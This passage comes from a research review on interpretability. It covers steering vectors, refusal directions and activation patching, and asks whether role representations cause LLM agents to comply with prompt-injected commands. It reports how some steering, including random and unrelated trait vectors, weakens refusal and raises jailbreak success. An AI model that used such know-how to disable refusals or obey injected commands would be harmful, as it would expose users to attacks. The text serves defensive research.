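They computed that direction in three ways. The first, also used in the 2024 study, averages the differences between harmful and harmless prompts. The second, singular value decomposition, finds the direction that accounts for the most squared length in those differences, which may be close to their average. The third, principal component analysis, subtracts the average and then finds the direction in which the differences vary most. All three worked in Qwen, but only the first two worked in Llama. Wang and colleagues conclude that distinct directions can give comparable control. The Qwen result supports this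 better, because the two methods that worked in Llama may have found nearly the same direction.

The 2024 study found that one direction is enough to control this kind of refusal, but other directions can control it too. Similarly, if steering along one "user" vector changes compliance, other vectors with different meanings might change it just as much.

Steering along different directions can also have much the same effect. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) computed a separate direction for each of 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals for safety and refusals because the model lacks an ability. The directions were geometrically distinct, but steering along any of them produced the same trade-off between refusing harmful requests and refusing harmless ones.

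### Recognising harm and refusing

The 2024 direction came from comparing harmful with harmless prompts, which differ both in whether they are harmful and in whether the model refuses them. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, as described in *Minionese*, Zhao and colleagues (2025) extracted a harmfulness direction from the request itself and a refusal direction from the text just after it, and showed by intervention that the two directions are separable. Under some jailbreaks, the model stopped refusing although its activations still represented the request as harmful.

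A cue can therefore raise compliance either by making the model represent a request as less harmful or by stopping it from refusing a request it still represents as harmful.

Wang and colleagues' experiments also suggest that the 2024 direction, which was derived from harmful requests, does not represent refusing as such. When they told the models to refuse every request, however harmless, removing this direction did little to stop the refusals. They then built new vectors from pairs of refusing and helpful replies to the same harmless question, but even five dimensions did not control refusal reliably. With those dimensions removed, Llama still refused and Qwen produced incoherent text.

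They take this as a sign that refusal in general has a richer geometry, but a simpler possible explanation is when they recorded the activations. They recorded those for harmful requests at the end of the prompt, before any reply, and those for general refusal at the end of a finished reply. The model has already refused by then, so its activations may hold little of what led to the refusal.

However, a vector can have a very large effect on refusal while overlapping little with the standard, harm-based refusal direction. Zhong and Li built a compliant-persona vector by contrasting prompts telling the model to answer everything with prompts telling it to deflect, withhold or refuse, so the vector comes from instructed refusal. Its cosine with the harm-based direction was only −0.18 in Llama-3.1-8B and −0.28 in Qwen2.5-7B. Yet adding it nearly abolished refusals of harmful requests in Llama,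 as described earlier, and cut them from 69.0% to 31.9% in Qwen.

Part of the reason may be the length of the added vector. A cosine measures only the angle between two vectors, but the shift along the refusal direction equals the cosine times the added vector's length. For example, a vector 20 units long whose cosine with the refusal direction is −0.18 moves the activations 3.6 units away from refusal. If harmful and harmless requests normally differ by 4 units along that direction, this shift removes 90% of the difference.

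Zhong and Li's results also show why a fall in refusals is a poor measure of compliance. In Llama, refusals fell by 96 percentage points, but harmful answers rose by only 41. The other 56% of replies were neither refusals nor harmful answers, and were typically incoherent or off-topic. Role experiments that check whether an agent uploaded a file avoid this problem.

### Vectors built for unrelated traits

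Vectors meant to steer traits other than refusal can also change how often a model refuses. *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* tested vectors for traits such as openness, sycophancy and self-awareness in six models. On plain harmful requests, the vectors typically changed the rate of harmful compliance by less than 15 percentage points. When simple jailbreak templates were added to the requests, some vectors raised the rate by up to 57 points and others lowered it by up to 50.

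In five of the six models, a vector's cosine with the refusal direction strongly predicted its effect on jailbreak success, with correlations between −0.92 and −0.95. The smallest model showed no such relationship. But when the researchers removed the overlapping part from the vectors and steered again, the average effect shrank by only about 15–25% in the larger models.

The same gap between prediction and causation appears throughout the role experiments. Overlap can correlate with the effect at −0.93 even if removing it eliminates only a small part of the effect. Suppose refusal depends equally on five directions, and each trait vector overlaps equally with all five. The overlap with any one direction would then predict the effect perfectly, but removing that direction would reduce the effect by only a fifth. The study suggests this kind of explanation, and adds that later layers may rebuild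 the removed part.

In *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?*, Li and Kasneci (2026) ran a follow-up with three traits and seven attack scenarios. The table gives average rates of harmful compliance.

| Condition | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-14B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 24.5% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Trait vector | 35.0% | 26.8% | 12.5% |
| Trait vector without its refusal component | 33.6% | 18.8% | 10.8% |
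| Trait vector without a learned component | 15.7% | 7.5% | 2.3% |

Removing the standard refusal component undid 45% of the increase in Qwen2.5-14B, but only 13% in Qwen2.5-7B and 15% in Llama-3.1-8B. Removing the learned component undid far more. Li and Kasneci found it by optimising for a direction whose removal would make the steered model at least as likely to begin a refusal as the unsteered one, while preserving the trait and not adding refusals of harmless requests.

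Removing the component is useful as a safety measure but is weak evidence about mechanism, because the optimisation rewarded more refusal regardless of what caused it. In Qwen2.5-7B, harmful compliance ended up almost 9 points below the rate without any steering, so the removal did more than reverse the trait vector's side effect.

*Steering Externalities* (2026) reports that vectors learned from harmless data, either to improve compliance with ordinary instructions or to produce JSON, substantially increased the success of jailbreaks. The vectors made the usual openings of a refusal less likely and moved the activations for harmful prompts closer to those for harmless ones. A vector that makes a model more willing to act on ordinary users' requests might well make jailbreaks more successful too.

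### How much a random vector does

Even steering with random vectors can make a model refuse less often. In *The Rogue Scalpel*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2025) steered several models with random vectors while presenting 100 harmful requests that the models always refused without steering. Harmful compliance rose from 0% to between 1% and 13%, depending on the model and the request. With 1,000 random vectors, it averaged 4.6% in Llama-3.1-8B and 3.8% in Qwen2.5-7B. Incoherent answers counted as safe, so garbled text doesn't explain these figures.

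The study also tested directions from a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations into features that people can often label. These features again averaged 4.6% in Llama, so an interpretable label did not make a vector safer. The harmful features had cosine similarities near zero with the refusal direction.

One of the researchers argues in a post, *Rogue Scalpel*, that overlap with a refusal direction can't explain why random vectors defeat refusal. A random vector has almost no overlap with any given direction. And a vector that defeats refusal on one request tends to fail on others, whereas a push against a general refusal direction should work on many. The argument is persuasive about overlap at the layer where the vector is added, but later layers might still turn the disturbance into weaker refusal.

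The results for the trait vectors and the random vectors are reasonably consistent. Large changes in compliance tend to come with overlap, while a small background effect occurs without it. This background effect is too small to explain a rise from almost 0% to almost 80% in the role experiments, though the comparison is loose because the random vectors were tested on harmful requests rather than injected commands. The background effect is large enough to matter when interpreting smaller changes.

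### Checking whether a "user" vector weakens refusal

The user–tool vector described earlier came from a single command, declared once as the user's and once as a tool's. gpt-oss-20b may resist this command partly because sending a private file to a stranger looks suspicious, and declaring that the user wrote it could make it look less so. The vector would then include this difference as well as the difference in role, and adding it could raise compliance by weakening refusal.

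Weaker refusal could be a later step in the causal chain that Ye and colleagues propose. The model might represent the command as coming from the user, treat it as less suspicious for that reason, and so comply. Weaker refusal is a rival explanation only if the vector changes refusal directly, in the same step as it changes role.

To tell these apart, an experimenter can measure the overlap at the layer where the vector is added, then steer separately with the vector's refusal component (the part along the refusal direction) and with the remainder, as in the control proposed earlier for the role component. If the remainder raised compliance about as much as the full vector and the refusal component did almost nothing, the effect would not depend on directly changing activations along this refusal direction. If only the refusal component raised compliance, the label "user" would be misleading.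 A result in between would be harder to interpret, because the model may represent a trusted speaker and a safe request along partly the same direction.

The trait experiments show that removing one standard direction isn't enough. A thorough check would also remove a harmfulness direction and a direction for refusal on instruction, after confirming that adding each one changes behaviour in the same model. *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026), a study of errors on medical questions, did part of this. It measured a cosine of −0.008 between refusal and one of its own directions. It also confirmed that its refusal vector changed behaviour, since seven prompts produced more refusals when steered towards refusal than when steered towards compliance, and none showed the reverse (p = 0.008).

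Tests on reasoning models such as gpt-oss-20b need extra care because, as *Beyond a Single Direction* (2026) reports, written reasoning disrupts simple steering of refusal. The paper compares directions taken at the end of the instruction with directions taken at the end of the reasoning. A role vector might not overlap with the directions from the end of the instruction but still affect those from the end of the reasoning.

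A behavioural test that adds the "user" vector to a harmful request actually made by the user would avoid some of these difficulties. The model already represents such text as the user's, so a vector that encodes only role should change little. If refusals fell and harmful answers rose, the vector would be doing something besides changing who the model treats as the speaker. Steering harmless commands in tool output, as suggested earlier, tests the opposite case, because the model has little reason to refuse them.

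Zhang and colleagues do not report in *steering role confusion* whether their steering direction overlaps with refusal, so weakened refusal may account for some of the rise in compliance they found. Zhong and Li measured how much their persona vector overlaps with refusal, but they did not remove the overlapping part and steer with the remainder.

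## The evidence each causal claim needs

No experiment on roles yet has every feature needed to show that a role representation causes compliance.

| Experiment | Sets the cue | Edits activations, text fixed | Positive control | Specificity control | Moves compliance both ways | More than one model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ye and colleagues, forged reasoning | Yes | No | – | – | – | For compliance only |
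| Ye and colleagues, fixed command | Yes | No | – | – | – | No |
| Mogford, steering | Yes | Yes | Failed | Random vector | Neither way | No |
| Mogford, patching | Yes | Yes | Whole passage worked | Failed | Down only | No |
| Zhang and colleagues, steering a web-page command | Yes | Yes | – | Random vector | Yes | No |
| Russinovich, role axis | Yes | Yes | Worked | For his behavioural direction | For his behavioural direction | Two, with opposite results |
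| Yu and colleagues, tool choice | No | Yes | Worked | Complementary patch | One way | No |
| Yu and colleagues, role labels on Slack attacks | No | Yes | Worked | Random direction | Neither way | Two |
| Balp-Straffon and colleagues, system authority | Yes | Yes | – | Worked in two of four conflicts | Up only | No |
| Lu and colleagues, cap on the assistant axis | Yes | Yes | – | None | Down only | Two |

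A dash means the experiment didn't need that feature. An experiment without an edit needs no control for one, and an experiment whose edit changed compliance needs no further evidence that its set-up can change it. Only the fixed-command experiment drew its cues at random, but most of the others ran the same request with and without the cue, which serves the same purpose.

The biggest gap spans the columns. Nobody has tested both keeping a cue in the text while holding the role component at its no-cue value, and removing the cue while holding the component at its with-cue value. Mogford's role swap attempted half of this, but the swap was too small to interpret. Capping the assistant axis blocks a shift, but it applies the same fixed limit to every prompt.

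### Association, intervention and counterfactual

Joshi and colleagues sort claims about a model's internals by the three levels of causal question that Pearl distinguishes. For roles, the questions are:

- Association: do commands with a higher "user" reading get more compliance?
- Intervention: does changing the role representation change how often the model complies?
- Counterfactual: this agent uploaded this file. Would it have done so if it had represented this command as tool output?

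Evidence for one causal claim does not establish a stronger one. For example, an edit that changes refusal shows that editing at that location affects the model's behavior on the tested prompts, but not that the experimenter has found *the* refusal mechanism or that the edit will work on new jailbreaks.

Steering belongs to the middle level. If adding more of a vector changes the model's behaviour, Joshi and colleagues call that vector a control handle. It is a stronger claim that the model represents a role along the vector, because this means the model itself uses this variable to produce its output. Pulling a car's handbrake slows the car, but this doesn't show that the driver used the handbrake at the last junction. Before accepting the stronger claim, Joshi and colleagues would want to see the vector work on other kinds of text, affect little else, and combine predictably with the model's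 other computations.

Joshi and colleagues consider counterfactual claims largely unverifiable at present. That seems too pessimistic in one respect, because an experimenter can run a model twice on the same prompt, with and without an edit. Comparing results prompt by prompt is useful even when the question is about averages. Suppose an edit lowers compliance from 80 prompts in 100 to 40. It may have stopped compliance on 40 prompts and started it on none, or stopped it on 60 and started it on 20. The second result would look much more like a general disturbance. It is harder to choose an edit that amounts to "the model had represented this as tool output" and to decide what else should stay fixed. One of the open questions Joshi and colleagues list is when activation patching gives the true counterfactual answer.

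### When reliable control is enough

Nanda and colleagues (2025) would judge interpretability research by its results on well-chosen practical tasks, a view that Joshi and colleagues summarise and criticise. By this standard, a vector that reliably prevents prompt injection is a success whether or not it matches a variable in the model.

A company can reasonably choose a defence based on how often attacks succeed with and without it, and how much it degrades ordinary work. Russinovich's defence could be worth using even if its vector has nothing to do with roles. Monitoring requires even less evidence, since a role reading that is only a by-product can still help detect attacks, as long as it keeps accompanying them.

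An edit that controls compliance on tested attacks may fail when the attacks change. Yu and colleagues estimated a direction from three families of attack and tried it on a fourth, where it kept 70–75% of the reduction in compliance they got by using all four families. But on Llama-3.1-8B, editing with a fixed direction did not reduce compliance under adaptive attacks, which change in response to the defence. Compliance was 26.3% without the edit and 27.4% with it.

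If wording can raise compliance without shifting the role representation, an attacker can use such wording and keep the role reading low. A developer deciding whether to train models to separate roles more sharply also has to consider whether this is possible. Joshi and colleagues make the general point that success on a practical task supports a broader conclusion only if it rules out explanations that would allow success on the task but failure at the real goal.

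### Dormant pathways

An edit can also change behaviour by a route that the model never uses. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* demonstrates this with a tiny network that copies its input to its output. From an input *x*, it computes three hidden values, (*x*, 0, *x*), and then

output = 0 × first + 2 × second + 1 × third

The first value varies with the input but has no effect on the output. The second could affect the output but is always zero. All the information passes through the third.

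Suppose the input is 1 for tool text and 5 for user text, and the output is the tendency to comply. An experimenter copies parts of the "user" state into the "tool" state.

| State | First | Second | Third | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool text | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| User text | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Tool text with the first value from user text | 5 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Tool text with the second value from user text | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
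| Tool text with the third value from user text | 1 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Tool text patched along a mix of first and second | 3 | 2 | 1 | 5 |

The direction in the last row is *v* = (1, 1, 0)/√2. The tool state has a coordinate of 1/√2 along it, and the user state has 5/√2. Copying the user state's coordinate to the tool state therefore adds (4/√2) × *v* = (2, 2, 0), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The patch works perfectly, although neither value it changes carries information to the output in normal use. The two texts differ along *v* because of the first value, and the patch turns that difference into a change in the second.

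The same study found a similar case in GPT-2 Small, in a task where the model must work out which of two people receives something. Patching along a direction found by optimisation in one feed-forward layer reduced the model's preference for the right name by 46.7%, although patching the entire layer slightly increased that preference. When the part of the direction that could not affect the layer's output was removed, the reduction fell to 13.5%. A direction in the residual stream kept most of its effect under the same test (127.5%, down from 140.7%). The study argues that residual-stream patches are less prone to this problem. This is reassuring because the role experiments edit the residual stream.

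Directions found by optimisation are the most at risk of acting through a dormant value, because the search selects for any effect on the output. In the toy network, the difference of means is (4, 0, 4), so adding it to the tool state leaves the dormant value unchanged and produces exactly the natural user state. But a difference of means from one set of prompts can still contain features that never vary in the prompts where an experimenter later uses it.

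Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object that even intuitive and desirable explanations can count as illusions under this definition. They attribute the illusions found in practice to how the directions were trained and evaluated. The toy network shows why the definition is difficult. If we split its hidden state into the part along *v* and everything else, *v* carries the whole signal in this description, because the part along *v* contributes (*x*/√2) × √2 = *x* to the output and the rest contributes zero.

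The original study acknowledges this about its toy example, but argues that in a real transformer, redrawing the axes in this way would mean mixing activations from separate components. So patching along a direction isn't enough by itself. The experimenter also needs evidence about which components write to the direction and which read from it. The two sides may disagree less than the titles suggest, because Atticus Geiger is an author of both the reply and the published version of the original study.

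### Unnatural states and overshooting

An intervention can also succeed misleadingly by pushing the model into a state it never reaches by itself. *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) tested three common methods, including difference-of-means vectors, and found that all three moved activations away from their natural distribution. Using only natural values doesn't prevent this. If natural states fill a circle of radius 1 around the origin, then (1, 0) and (0, 1) are both natural, but taking one coordinate from each can give (1, 1), which is outside the circle at a distance of 1.41 from the centre.

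Such a shift doesn't undermine a claim about behaviour if later layers don't respond to it, but it is misleading if it activates a normally inactive part of the network. In Grant and colleagues' example, a small network labels a state A if any of three units is active, and B otherwise. Each class has two variants. Natural A states activate the first or second unit, and no natural state activates the third. Adding the difference between the class averages turns both B variants into A, but one variant activates the first unit, as natural A states can, while the other activates only the third. An experimenter who checked only the labels would count two successes and miss that one of them used a pathway the network doesn't normally use.

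Grant and colleagues propose moving edited states back into the region spanned by natural A states. In their example, the label change then disappears, which they take to confirm that the unnatural state caused it. But the correction moves both edited states to the midpoint between the two natural A variants, which the network also labels B. The check would therefore reject an average of two genuine A states. This makes the result ambiguous when the label change disappears, though a change that survives the correction is still good evidence.

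They also show that an edit can look harmless in one context and change the answer in another, so they recommend testing edits in several contexts and reporting how far they go outside the natural range. For example, a "user" vector tested only on file uploads might have a different effect when the agent handles a calendar.

Steering between two natural states can take a model through unnatural ones. In Llama-3.1-8B, the average activations for the seven days of the week form a loop. Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, steered from one day to another in a straight line, and the model's probabilities jumped between days that are not neighbours. Steering around the loop took the model through the days in order. If roles also lie on a curve, the model may never use the state halfway along the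 straight line between "tool" and "user" for text whose origin is unclear. A steady rise in compliance as steering strength increases would then be weaker evidence that the model's own shifts in role representation cause its compliance.

In *MoRFI*, Dimakopoulos, Cohen and Konstas (2026) found that fine-tuning models on facts they had not known made them worse at recalling facts they had known. Llama-3.1-8B answered 17.8% of questions correctly after training only on unknown facts, compared with 33.3% after training only on known ones. Steering along one well-chosen direction worked by overshooting and raised accuracy to 23.8%. Steering the same way along directions that fine-tuning had left unchanged mostly lowered accuracy, so the effect was fairly specific.

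But the best steering strengths pushed the chosen features well past their levels in the model trained on known facts. This produced a state unlike that of either model, rather than undoing the change that fine-tuning had made. Dimakopoulos and colleagues conclude that the directions influence recall, but that this does not show that they are the mechanism of forgetting.

The same could happen with roles. Suppose declaring the user as the source moves a command's activations 3 units along the role direction, while steering along that direction doesn't change compliance below 8 units and raises it by 70 points at 12. The direction can control compliance, but a 3-unit shift alone can't produce the declaration's effect. It therefore helps to steer by the same amount that the cue moves the activations, as suggested earlier for the web-page command.

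### Matching the wording to the evidence

Joshi and colleagues annotated 186 claims in 50 interpretability papers and found that roughly half could be read as stronger than the evidence supported. They attribute this mostly to loose vocabulary, such as "encodes" or "mediates", rather than unreliable results. More exact wording would also help with claims about role representations.

| Claim, from weakest to strongest | Evidence needed | Suitable wording |
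|---|---|---|
| The reading predicts compliance | New texts, a reading taken before the reply, and a comparison among texts with the same cue | "Userness predicted compliance among templates that named the same source." |
| The cue changes both | The experimenter sets the cue and measures both effects in the same model | "Naming the user as the source raised Userness and compliance." |
| Editing activations changes compliance | Fixed text, matched controls, edits in both directions, and a check for general damage | "Adding this vector over the command raised compliance. Matched vectors did not." |
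| The role component carries the cue's effect | Blocking the component with the cue present, and inserting it with the cue absent | "Holding the role component at its no-cue value removed X of the cue's Y points." |
| The same holds across models | The same test in several model families, including any failures | "The role component carried most of the effect in four of the five models we tested." |

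The second claim needs "and", as in "the declaration raised Userness and compliance". Writing "by" or "through", as in "the declaration raised compliance by raising Userness", makes the fourth claim. Describing the edit as "adding this vector" is safer than "making the model think the user wrote it", unless a separate test has shown that the edit changes how the model represents the speaker.

Evidence for the third claim does not automatically support the fourth, as the overshooting example shows.

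### Blocking and inserting the role component

The fourth claim requires an experiment that separates the cue from the role component. For a declaration that the user wrote a command, it could go as follows:

1. Estimate the role direction from neutral passages under real user and tool tags, so that the declaration plays no part in it.
2. Write each prompt in two versions, one with the declaration and one with filler of the same length that names no source. The command then has the same wording and position in both.
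3. Run both versions and record the command's activations at each layer.
4. Block: run the version with the declaration again, but hold the role component over the command at its recorded no-cue value.
5. Insert: run the version without the declaration again, but hold the role component at the value it had with the declaration.

With *d* as the role direction scaled to length 1 and *h* as the current activations at one token, both edits have the form

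new state = *h* + (recorded coordinate − *d* · *h*) × *d*

where the recorded coordinate comes from the same token and layer in the other version. The experimenter has to repeat the edit at every layer from the chosen one onwards. Otherwise later layers can read the declaration again and restore the shift.

Suppose compliance is 70% with the declaration and 10% without it, so the total effect is 60 points.

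| Condition | Chain | Fork | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cue present, nothing edited | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| Cue present, role component held at its no-cue value | 10% | 70% | 25% |
| Cue absent, role component set to its cue value | 70% | 10% | 40% |
| Cue absent, nothing edited | 10% | 10% | 10% |

In the mixture, the declaration alone adds 15 points, the role shift alone adds 30, and another 15 appear only when the two occur together. Blocking the role shift therefore removes 45 of the 60 points (75%), while inserting it without the declaration produces only 30 (50%). A paper should report both results, since neither alone describes what the role component does.

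Joshi and colleagues recommend testing in both directions for a similar reason. Inserting a component shows whether it is enough to produce a behaviour, and blocking it shows whether the behaviour depends on it. The two tests can give very different results. In one variant of Coconut, Aswal and colleagues found that the intermediate reasoning vectors strongly influenced the answer, but the model did better without them. Removing the vectors raised arithmetic accuracy from 30.8% to 39.1%, yet copying them from a normal run into a run on a different problem restored the original behaviour better than copying any other set of positions.

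Several controls would make the result easier to interpret:

- Swap the whole state over the command in both directions, as a positive control. If this doesn't change compliance, the cue works through other tokens.
- Swap a different component by an equal amount, ideally one that separates two formats of the same declaration.
- Replace the role component with one from another prompt that has the same cue. Compliance should hardly change, and if it does, the patching itself is causing damage.
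- Check that the agent still summarises the page, and measure how far the edited states lie outside the natural range.

The last of these matters because blocking and inserting do not rule out a dormant pathway. In the toy network, setting the coordinate of the user state (5, 0, 5) along *v* to the tool value gives (3, −2, 5). The output is then 2 × (−2) + 5 = 1, the same as for tool text, so the misleading direction passes both tests. It can be detected from the second value, which is always zero in natural states but becomes 2 in one test and −2 in the other.

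The estimate also depends on how well *d* captures the role. If *d* misses part of the role representation, blocking will usually remove too little of the effect. If *d* includes something else that raises compliance, such as instruction status or weaker refusal, blocking will remove too much, and the excess will be wrongly attributed to the role. Repeating the test with instruction status also held fixed would show how much the second problem matters.

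Two hundred prompts in each condition are enough to distinguish the mixture from a chain or a fork, though not to tell 70% mediation from 80%. With that sample, the 95% interval around a fall from 70% to 25% is about 9 points either way, even without using the fact that both conditions share the same prompts.

### Repeating the test in other models

To support a general claim, the experimenter should fix the procedure in advance and apply it to models from different developers. The role direction and the layers will differ between models, so the method for choosing them has to stay the same. The experimenter should also run a separate whole-state swap on each model.

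Even if the role component carried the cue's effect in all five models tested, the share of all models where it does would remain very uncertain, with a 95% Wilson interval of 57–100%. That interval also assumes the five are a random sample of all models, whereas researchers usually choose models with open weights that fit on their hardware.
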